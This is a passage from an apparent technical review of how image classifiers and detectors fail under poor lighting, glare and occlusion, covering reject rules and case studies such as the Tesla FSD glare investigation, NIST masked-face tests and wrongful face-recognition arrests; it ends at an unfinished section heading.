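The premise about ordinary features also applies to occlusion, since covering part of a bus can give it the features of a lorry. The visible front of the bus may distinguish it from any real lorry, but a network that learned to rely on side windows may not have kept the information from the front.

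A classifier's doubt about its label is a poor sign that an image comes from a new source, but it is closer to what a user needs when the danger is a wrong label. A system that flags every dusk picture as unfamiliar also rejects the dusk pictures of buses that were labelled correctly. This may help explain why plain confidence followed accuracy better than newer scores did on ImageNet-ES.

Li and colleagues argue that for mild covariate shifts, it is often better to label a picture correctly than to flag it. Designers try to keep a network's output the same under such changes, and if they succeed, they remove the signal that a detector would use. Pursuing both aims can reduce accuracy. Outlier exposure, for example, trains a network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated pictures. In a test with CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted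 images by more than 10%.

A deployed camera will capture both known objects in bad light and unknown objects. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that detectors have more trouble separating known from unknown classes when the known ones have undergone a covariate shift. A threshold strict enough to reject an unfamiliar tram may therefore also reject many shaded buses.

### The case for detection

Defenders of OOD detection can accept that a perfect detector is impossible and still want an imperfect one. A detector that catches half of the dangerous pictures may be worth having if its false alarms do little harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

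Engineers can also train a detector on examples of what they want it to detect. Hodge and colleagues note that detectors trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar data tend to outperform others, but they need complete and relevant examples, which is a severe limit when the objects are unknown. Li's team trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Shade and fences are easier to anticipate, and engineers can photograph buses in shade and behind fences. But they can also use those photographs to teach the classifier the correct label, as Mishra and Lone did with road signs at night.

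Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the model had been trained on them. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But a check for this mistake in 24 standard pairs of collections flagged only one, which is hard for other reasons. In 19 corrected tests, detectors that had no examples of the unfamiliar class still did worse than a classifier trained on such examples. Balachandran concludes that the results reinforce Li's criticism.

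A more promising approach is to design the score to detect wrong labels rather than new sources. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that confidence is a single number, so in a vision transformer with 768 features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves it practically unchanged. Most feature distances add little to confidence because they mainly measure how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, uses the feature information that confidence does not reflect.

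1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly labelled training images vary most.
2. It measures how far the rest of a new image's features lie from those of training images in the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the confidence into percentiles, using correctly labelled validation images.
4. It combines the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary images.

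If s_m is the percentile for confidence, s_r the one for typicality and w the weight, the score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

If a classifier labels a bus as a lorry, CANARY compares the image's features with those of real lorries. A trace of the bus's destination board in those features might then count against the label, even if the classifier doesn't use it. In 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, CANARY ranked correct labels above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence was a poor guide to whether their labels were correct. For two versions of the same transformer, the gains averaged 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, so CANARY leaves most of the problem unsolved.

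*RAT* (2025) instead scores a label by how much the image must change before the classifier assigns a different one. This is the same distance to the class boundary that Paiton and colleagues measured. On all 15 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, this score detected wrong labels better than the alternatives tested.

### Refusing to label a picture

A reject rule can use any of these scores in place of confidence. Coverage is the share of pictures the system labels, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. The table shows the effect of two confidence thresholds on the 1,000 day and 1,000 dusk pictures from the worked example.

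| Light and threshold | Labelled | Wrong labels let through | Correct labels refused | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no threshold | 1,000 | 121 | 0 | 12.1% |
| Day, 0.7 | 900 | 79 | 58 | 8.8% |
| Day, 0.9 | 700 | 35 | 214 | 5.0% |
| Dusk, no threshold | 1,000 | 395 | 0 | 39.5% |
| Dusk, 0.7 | 700 | 215 | 120 | 30.7% |
| Dusk, 0.9 | 400 | 80 | 285 | 20.0% |

By day, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 44 errors but withholds 156 more correct labels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors and refusals do. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c, a calibrated classifier with confidence p should refuse when the expected loss from answering, 1 − p, exceeds c. Refusing to label a retinal photograph may mean another appointment, whereas there is almost no harm in refusing a holiday photograph.

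Suppose an error carries ten times the penalty of a refusal, which makes 0.9 the right confidence threshold. By day, the penalties are 35 for errors and 30 for refusals, a total of 65, compared with 100 for refusing every picture. At dusk, the same threshold gives 80 for errors and 60 for refusals, a total of 140, so refusing every picture would be better. The threshold still stops most of the errors at dusk, but the answers it lets through are less than 90% accurate.

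*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured this decline on digitally corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a new hospital. As the shift grew, the results fell further below those of an ideal system that refuses all the wrong labels before any correct ones. Temperature scaling improved ECE but did not close this gap. With two classes, dividing every picture's logits by the same number cannot change how the pictures rank by confidence, so a mislabelled bus that ranks above a correctly labelled one stays above it. Ensembles can change the ranking, and they improved both calibration and refusals.

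Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. *ShiftGuard* (2026) used 250 labelled images to try to certify that no more than 5% of accepted labels would be wrong. Methods based on feature distance could not meet the target. Other methods obtained certificates, but these apply only to new images from the same distribution, so a guarantee based on daytime images does not cover images taken at dusk. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes covariate shift as a critical but underexplored problem for systems that can decline to give a label.

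### Narrow concepts and questions about ambiguous cases

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, proposed building such caution into learning itself. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed that a learner form a conservative concept, a narrow boundary around the typical members of a class that would leave out strange cases, even if that excluded some real members. They also proposed inductive ambiguity identification, in which a learner detects that its training examples do not settle how to classify a new case and asks a person. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) similarly asked how a system could recognise unfamiliar conditions and respond cautiously.

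A narrow boundary around the toy lorry cluster would exclude the over-bright bus and the bus behind the blank wall, but not the bus behind the container. Asking about ambiguous cases can work better. If every training bus appears by day (d = 1) and every lorry in the dark (d = −1), the scores 4(a − b) and (a − b) + 3d fit those pictures equally well but disagree elsewhere.

| Picture of a bus | Using 4(a − b) | Using (a − b) + 3d | Average of the two |
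|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, in the dark | Bus, 0.98 | Lorry, 0.88 | Bus, 0.55 |
| Behind a container, by day | Lorry, 0.98 | Bus, 0.88 | Lorry, 0.55 |
| Behind a container, in the dark | Lorry, 0.98 | Lorry, 0.98 | Lorry, 0.98 |

A system that kept both scores would flag the first two pictures for checking and make a confident error on the last. Ensembles are a practical approximation of this, and their confidence can fall on shifted images partly because their networks disagree. But the networks usually differ only in their random starting points. If all of them learn to use darkness as evidence for a lorry, they will agree on the wrong label.

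Other systems implement parts of the proposals. CANARY's comparison with the predicted class resembles a conservative concept. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) adds a "not known" answer that passes the decision to a person. The method finds each class's centre by averaging the softmax outputs of all training images in that class that the classifier labelled correctly. The limit is the distance from that centre to the closest training image that the classifier labelled wrongly. The system answers "not known" for any new image farther from the centre than this limit.

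The limit excludes all the errors made on the training images, but a new error can fall inside it. The method uses only the softmax output, which is the same for the bus behind the container as for an ordinary lorry, so it cannot separate the two. Its tests used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Deferring to a person also requires someone who can answer in time, which is realistic for a photo archive but not for a car approaching a half-hidden bus.

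## Crashes and track tests of road vehicles

Driver-assistance systems already rely on the driver to take over when they cannot cope, which works only if the driver learns of the problem in time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it throughout. Since 2024 the US road-safety regulator has been investigating whether FSD warns the driver in time when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras.

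### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury.

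On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). By then the case included nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

The alleged defect also became more specific than the 2024 description, a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the allegation was that one component, the degradation detection system, failed to detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. Tesla developed this component when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, which left FSD dependent on cameras alone. The component works like a reject option for the whole camera view, because it is meant to detect when the images are no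 longer good enough to drive by.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

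These findings cover two separate failures. A car can lose track of the vehicle ahead in glare and still warn its driver, or it can track that vehicle correctly while failing to detect the glare. The summary does not give separate counts of crashes with a late warning and crashes with none, so it is unclear which was more common.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis (2026) extends the concern to the updated system as well as the original. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more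 recent incidents that might be related.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, according to a news story reposted by FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group. The story concerns a separate investigation of FSD, but the argument applies equally to glare, because a driver watching the road can see the sun in the windscreen without an alert. Regulators answer that many drivers in that investigation reported getting no warning before the car behaved erratically.

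On a call with investors in April 2025, Tesla described a technique it calls direct photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Using the sensor's readings more directly could preserve detail that later processing would discard, but it could not recover detail from pixels that glare has already overexposed.

When the agency upgraded the case, Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg News, whose story Transport Topics carried.

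### The request of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as airborne dust or a light source, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Headlamps may clear ordinary darkness, according to a footnote, so the case is more about blinded cameras than night driving. The footnote adds that wipers may clear rain and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the sensor.

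Several of the agency's requests would separate missed detections from wrong labels, which crash reports do not distinguish. The agency asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If glare sharply reduced the detection distance, the система would probably miss objects, whereas if it reduced only the classification distance, the car would still detect an object but might label it wrongly.

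In other requests, NHTSA treated the degradation detector as a classifier with two classes, "clear" and "degraded". It asked for the cutoff used by two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for their counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and missed impairments. It also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and what confidence value triggers an alert. In these terms, a missed impairment is a wrong "clear" label, and the answers could show whether the detector was nearly sure of that label or just short of its cutoff.

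False alarms matter because a car that slows down for harmless glare annoys its driver and may surprise the driver behind. The agency asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce such false alarms, and about any effect those changes had on missed impairments. It also asked why a 2024 change turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which could make drivers more likely to overlook it.

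The drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency therefore listed 15 examples of Tesla's public messages and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a post described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website, by contrast, has a footnote stating that the driver must actively supervise the system.

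The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash, the material on photon counting and the documents related to an internal Tesla paper titled "Radar Saves Us". In early December 2026 the case still appeared to be open, with no recall announced.

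### A trailer across a Florida highway

An older Tesla crash is often cited as an example of lighting causing a camera to miss an object. At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S hit the side of a trailer crossing its path and went underneath, killing the car's driver. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance package, and travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a road with a 65 mph limit. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

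The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the crash probably happened because the truck driver failed to yield and the car's driver was inattentive, having relied too much on the automation. The statement of probable cause does not mention the sky, but it lists Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

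The car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate. According to New Equipment Digest, the board found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so. If that is right, the car might well have hit the trailer under a grey sky too. The system clearly missed the trailer, but the crash is weak evidence that brightness caused the missed detection.

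### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

In the second crash, the system did detect the person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a street away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The vehicle combined radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light (KPBS, 2019), so this was not a failure of a camera working alone.

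NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the label several times, according to Fortune (2019). The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

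The label matters here because it affects how the object is expected to move. A vehicle usually continues along its lane, while a person with a bicycle may be crossing it. At the car's approach speed of 45 mph (72 km/h), 5.6 seconds corresponds to about 113 metres. Firm braking on a dry road can stop a car from that speed in about 30 metres, so the detection came early enough to be useful, but the car still hit her at 39 mph.

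By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was designed to handle. Uber's design prevented emergency braking in such cases and relied on the human operator. Uber had also turned off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not list darkness as a cause. In its findings,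 it described the misclassification as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed adequately.

Changing labels suggest low confidence but do not prove it, because a classifier can give 95% to "vehicle" in one frame and 95% to something else in the next. Without the scores, Herzberg's case is a series of wrong labels of unknown confidence. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

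### Braking for pedestrians on a test track

On a track, engineers can set the light and speed in advance, and they count both the runs in which the car stops and those in which it doesn't. These tests are not designed to find the worst possible scene, unlike the automated searches on driving images.

The American Automobile Association tested four saloon cars with pedestrian braking in 2019. At 20 mph (32 km/h) in daylight, the cars hit a dummy of an adult crossing the road in 60% of runs. They hit a child-sized dummy that darted out from between two parked cars in 89%. The second test involved occlusion but also left less time to brake, so the difference cannot be attributed to recognition alone. The association found the systems ineffective at night.

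The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a test of reflective clothing in January 2025. Its researchers drove three 2023 vehicle models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, including black clothes and clothes with reflective strips.

| Vehicle | Result over all runs |
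|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Hit the dummy in 84% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Hit the dummy in 88% |
| Subaru Forester | Avoided the dummy in all runs but one |

The institute concluded that reflective strips, which help drivers notice a person, can make that person harder for some braking systems to recognise. This may happen because the strips shine so brightly in the headlamps that the camera records separate bright bars and loses the outline of the body between them. The image would then resemble an object behind a fence, even though nothing stands in front of the person. The totals in the table combine all the clothing and lighting conditions, so they show how differently the three vehicles performed but don't isolate the effect of the strips. The Forester's result shows that equipment already on sale could do the task.

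When a vehicle hits a dummy, its software may have missed the dummy, detected it too late, or given it a score too low to justify braking. The collision alone does not show which of these happened, but engineers could tell them apart by recording the detector's output in each run along with the speed at impact.

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which required new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, with a general deadline of September 2029. A carmakers' trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The standard tests whether the car stops and does not require the software to label the pedestrian correctly.

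### Which of the four outcomes occurred

| Case | What the system did | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in glare, fog or dust | Did not notice the impaired cameras, or warned too late | A rejection that should have happened and didn't, or came too late |
| Additional FSD crashes | Also lost the vehicle ahead or never detected it | Missed detection |
| Florida, 2016 | Did not identify the crossing truck | Missed detection |
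| Arizona, 2018 | Tracked a pedestrian under changing labels | Wrong labels, confidence unknown |
| Dummies struck on test tracks | Did not brake, or not enough | Probably missed or late detection |

None of these cases has been shown to be an example of confident misrecognition. This is partly because glare and fog weaken the features of everything behind them, which lowers a detector's scores. Detectors discard low-scoring detections, so many objects that might have been mislabeled are missed instead.

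Crash records are also a biased sample of errors. A car that mistakes a half-hidden bus for a lorry, even with 99% confidence, will normally still brake, so no crash is recorded. The errors that lead to crashes are mostly those in which the car misses the obstacle or wrongly predicts that it will stay out of the way. Confident errors between similar vehicle types could therefore be common on the road without appearing in crash records.

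### Why the records seldom include confidence

The system gives no confidence score to an object it misses, and the scores for detected objects belong to the manufacturer. In December 2024, Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently. The company argued that they reveal how FSD works in reduced visibility, which data the cars record and how Tesla investigates a crash, and that competitors could use this information to improve their own products. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 reported incidents in a second letter (2025) and on eight in a third (2026).

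NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. NHTSA can still read what Tesla submits, so the secrecy limits outside researchers far more than it limits the investigation.

The *Washington Post* sued for some of the agency's Tesla records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge found that the crash descriptions and the data on hardware and software versions qualify as confidential. The judge was not persuaded that harm would follow from releasing data on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Without the description of a crash, a reader may learn that FSD was on but not whether the sun was low or a van blocked the view.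 Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same problem with redacted federal records of three more deaths.

Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

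### Crashes without miles

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles sounds like very few, but the number of vehicles is the wrong thing to divide by. The useful rate is

$$\text{crash rate in poor visibility} = \frac{\text{crashes in poor visibility}}{\text{miles driven in poor visibility}}$$

Suppose a system drives 100 million miles and has 100 crashes, nine of them in glare, fog or dust. Whether it crashes more often per mile in those conditions depends on how many of the miles it drove in them.

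| Share of miles in poor visibility | Crashes per million miles in poor visibility | Crashes per million miles otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Poor visibility makes a crash almost five times as likely in the first row and makes no real difference in the second. An analyst comparing the system with human drivers would also need the human drivers' crashes and miles in the same conditions. Drivers who switch FSD off when fog appears would complicate the analysis further, because the system's remaining miles in fog would come from drivers who trust it more or from lighter fog.

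According to one of the Tesla messages in the July letter, the worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year. Dividing the nine crashes by this total would give a tiny number with no bearing on glare, because the total includes all driving, by people or software, in any weather.

In its report on the Florida crash, the NTSB had already named exposure data (the record of how far and where automated systems drive) as a safety issue. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The requested figures begin in July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash in the case.

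## Errors in face recognition, weapon detection, eye clinics and wildlife cameras

NIST tests each developer's face recognition software on millions of government photographs and counts both correct and incorrect decisions, whereas crash records leave out the times a system worked. In 2020, when people in many countries began wearing masks in public, NIST used these tests to measure how accurate the software was when something covered most of a face.

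### Faces behind masks

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Each algorithm performed verification, as at a border desk, by comparing a good portrait from an application for immigration benefits with a webcam picture of a traveller entering the United States. Software drew a mask on the webcam picture. The collection held 6.2 million images of a million people.

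The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system rejects, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts. With the false match rate held to at most 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms had a false non-match rate of about 0.3% for unmasked travellers and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Some algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers rejected between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

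In November the same researchers published *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), which added 65 newer algorithms. The table shows the median algorithm's rate of failing to match masked people, divided by its rate for unmasked people.

| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 | 6 |
| Typical height | 25 | 20 |
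| Near the eyes | 36 | 30 |

Some developers reduced their false non-match rate on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. The best algorithms were about as accurate on masked faces as the best mid-2017 algorithms were on unmasked faces.

Occlusion clearly caused these errors, because the researchers used the same photographs with and without masks. But the drawn masks had a single colour and fitted every face. Ngan and colleagues warn that a real dark mask reflects little light, so a camera on automatic exposure might brighten the picture until the area around the eyes is overexposed. A real mask could then cause an exposure error as well as hiding part of the face, and a mask drawn on a finished photograph cannot reproduce that error.

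The false non-match rates combine three outcomes, none of which is a confident wrong label. Some algorithms found no face in the picture (a missed detection), some rejected the picture without processing it, and the rest compared the two faces and produced a similarity score below the cutoff.

### One mask or two

Compared with unmasked pictures, most algorithms accepted slightly fewer impostors when only the webcam picture had a mask, but 10 to 100 times as many at the same cutoff when both pictures had one. That increase would raise a false match rate of one in 100,000 to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

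A toy matcher shows how this could happen. It scores the upper and lower halves of two faces separately, from 0 to 1, and averages the results. Without masks, two pictures of the same person score 0.9 on each half, and pictures of two strangers score 0.3. A masked lower half scores 0.1 against a bare one and 0.9 against another masked one. The cutoff for a match is 0.7.

| | No masks | One mask | Two masks |
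|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Two strangers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Two strangers with similar eyes (0.6) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A mask in only one of the two photos lowers every similarity score, so the matcher misses the right person but does not accept a wrong one. If both photos show masks, the resemblance between the masks raises the score, and strangers with similar eyes pass the cutoff. The shipping container also added evidence for the wrong answer in the bus classifier.

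NIST tests algorithms without looking inside them, so its results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The increase in false matches is avoidable, since one algorithm from Idemia and one from Pensees kept roughly the same false match rate regardless of which pictures showed masks. Ngan and colleagues suggest an algorithm that first checks for a mask and, if it finds one, compares only the area around the eyes.

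### Searches that always return someone

A police search compares one picture, called the probe, with every picture in a gallery. NIST distinguishes two kinds of search. In identification, the system returns only candidates whose scores exceed a cutoff. In investigation, the cutoff is zero, so the system returns the most similar faces however low their scores are. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's account of the test, explains that investigation depends on a human reviewer, who must reject every candidate if the person in the probe is not in the gallery.

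Suppose shadow lowers the toy matcher's score for the right person to 0.50, while the most similar of several million strangers scores 0.55. A search with a cutoff of 0.7 misses the person and returns nobody, while a search with no cutoff ranks the stranger first. A poor probe image can therefore cause a miss in one system and a wrong candidate in another, even if both use the same algorithm.

Face recognition can be very accurate with a strict cutoff. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. At that rate, one in 1,000 searches for someone absent from the gallery returns a wrong candidate, whereas every such search returns one when there is no cutoff.

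NIST has since renamed the test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It was still running in August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in its search benchmark. NIST also continues to test verification. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 missed 1.08% of matches between border photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million.

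The search experiments that Neurotechnology lists use mugshots and photographs from visa applications, borders and kiosks, not stills from shop cameras. Even in tests of this kind, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide whether the match was correct.

Large galleries can also produce wrong candidates with high scores. If a gallery holds N images of other people, the expected number that exceed the cutoff is

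$$N \times \text{false match rate}$$

The Florida police database FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 false matches, all with high scores. The method that picked the most confident of 27 photographs had the same weakness.

### A shadowed face and a "93% match"

In August 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. He lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest, according to Good Morning America. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, sued in June 2026. The account below follows the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

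A police officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The suspect's face was at an angle to the camera and partly in shadow, and photographing the screen probably added glare and removed detail. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, apparently with these photographs, and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features".

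According to the complaint, this score is not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person. Suppose the gallery held photographs of the culprit and 38 innocent people that all scored above 93. Before considering other evidence, each of the 39 photographs would have about a 2.6% chance of being the culprit's. If the culprit's photograph was not in the gallery, every candidate was wrong.

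The software contributed to the arrest by returning a wrong candidate with a high score, which is a normal result of searching a large gallery. The sergeant allegedly passed on the score without the other candidates, their scores or a warning about the poor image. The investigating officer then had several ways to test the lead.

- The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, which is hard to reconcile with a home 300 miles away.
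- Dillon told the officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, which the officer could have looked for in the footage.
- Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. This is weaker evidence, since a visitor might arrive in another car.

According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of his application for an arrest warrant. He did include that the manager had picked Dillon from six photographs. She made that choice more than two months after the incident and wrote that she was 100% sure.

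The search had put Dillon in the line-up because he resembled the suspect, so her choice was not independent evidence. Police choose the other faces for their resemblance to the candidate, so the candidate will usually look most like the culprit even when he is innocent. An ensemble fails in a similar way when all its networks have learned the same misleading clue. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face searches, and more than half involved such a line-up.

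The poor light is only a suspected cause of the wrong match. A search with a clear frame from the original footage might have ranked someone else first, or returned Dillon again because the two men look alike. Running both searches on the same gallery would help settle this.

An earlier arrest in Detroit also involved occlusion. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Robert Williams alleged that police searched with a dim, blurry still of a shoplifter whose face was partly hidden by a hat and its shadow. The search returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph but not his newer one as a likely match, which suggests how much a result can depend on the particular pictures. The report sent to the police gave no score and carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification, but a detective called it a "hit" when requesting a warrant. In a later settlement,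 Detroit agreed to rules meant to prevent warrants based on unsubstantiated search results (ACLU, 2024).

US Department of Justice guidance treats a candidate as a lead, not as sufficient grounds for identification or arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongful-arrest suit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also denied immunity to the detective at this stage. These rules limit the harm from a wrong candidate but don't change how the search works.

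### A bag of crisps at a Maryland school

Weapon detectors continuously scan security camera footage and raise an alert when something looks like a gun. In October 2025, one made by Omnilert raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating crisps with friends after football practice and had put the empty bag in his pocket, according to The Baltimore Banner. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the bag.

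The system had mistaken the bag for a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colours and the student's grip on it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The student told a local television station that he held the bag with two hands and one finger out. His hands may have hidden part of the bag while the finger added a gun-like outline.

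The company attributes the error to the light, colour and grip, but this explanation does not come from an experiment. Engineers could test it by filming someone holding the same bag at the same spot, changing the light and the grip one at a time, and recording the detector's score. The alert shows only that the system's output met the conditions for raising one. Without the score and the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether this was a confident error or one that barely met those conditions.

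Low thresholds make sense for a weapon detector, because people could die if it misses a real gun. They also produce false alarms, especially in a large system. The district's system analyses footage from more than 7,000 cameras. Suppose it examined one picture per second from each camera for ten hours a day. That would be about 250 million pictures a day. If it misclassified a harmless object as a gun in one picture in 100 million, it would still raise two or three false alarms a day.

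Human reviewers are supposed to catch these errors. In Dillon's case, people repeated the software's mistake, but at Kenwood the district's security department looked at the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who had also received the alert, did not know it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police, according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025).

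Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but said the system had worked as intended, because its role is to pass possible threats to people quickly. *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun* reports this defence and another alert a few weeks later at nearby Parkville High School, where police moved students while they searched the building and found no threat. The defence is reasonable for a detector whose alerts go only to reviewers, but weaker when a principal can act on an alert before learning what the reviewers decided. Holding every alert until someone has reviewed it would avoid this problem but delay the response to a real gun.

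### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

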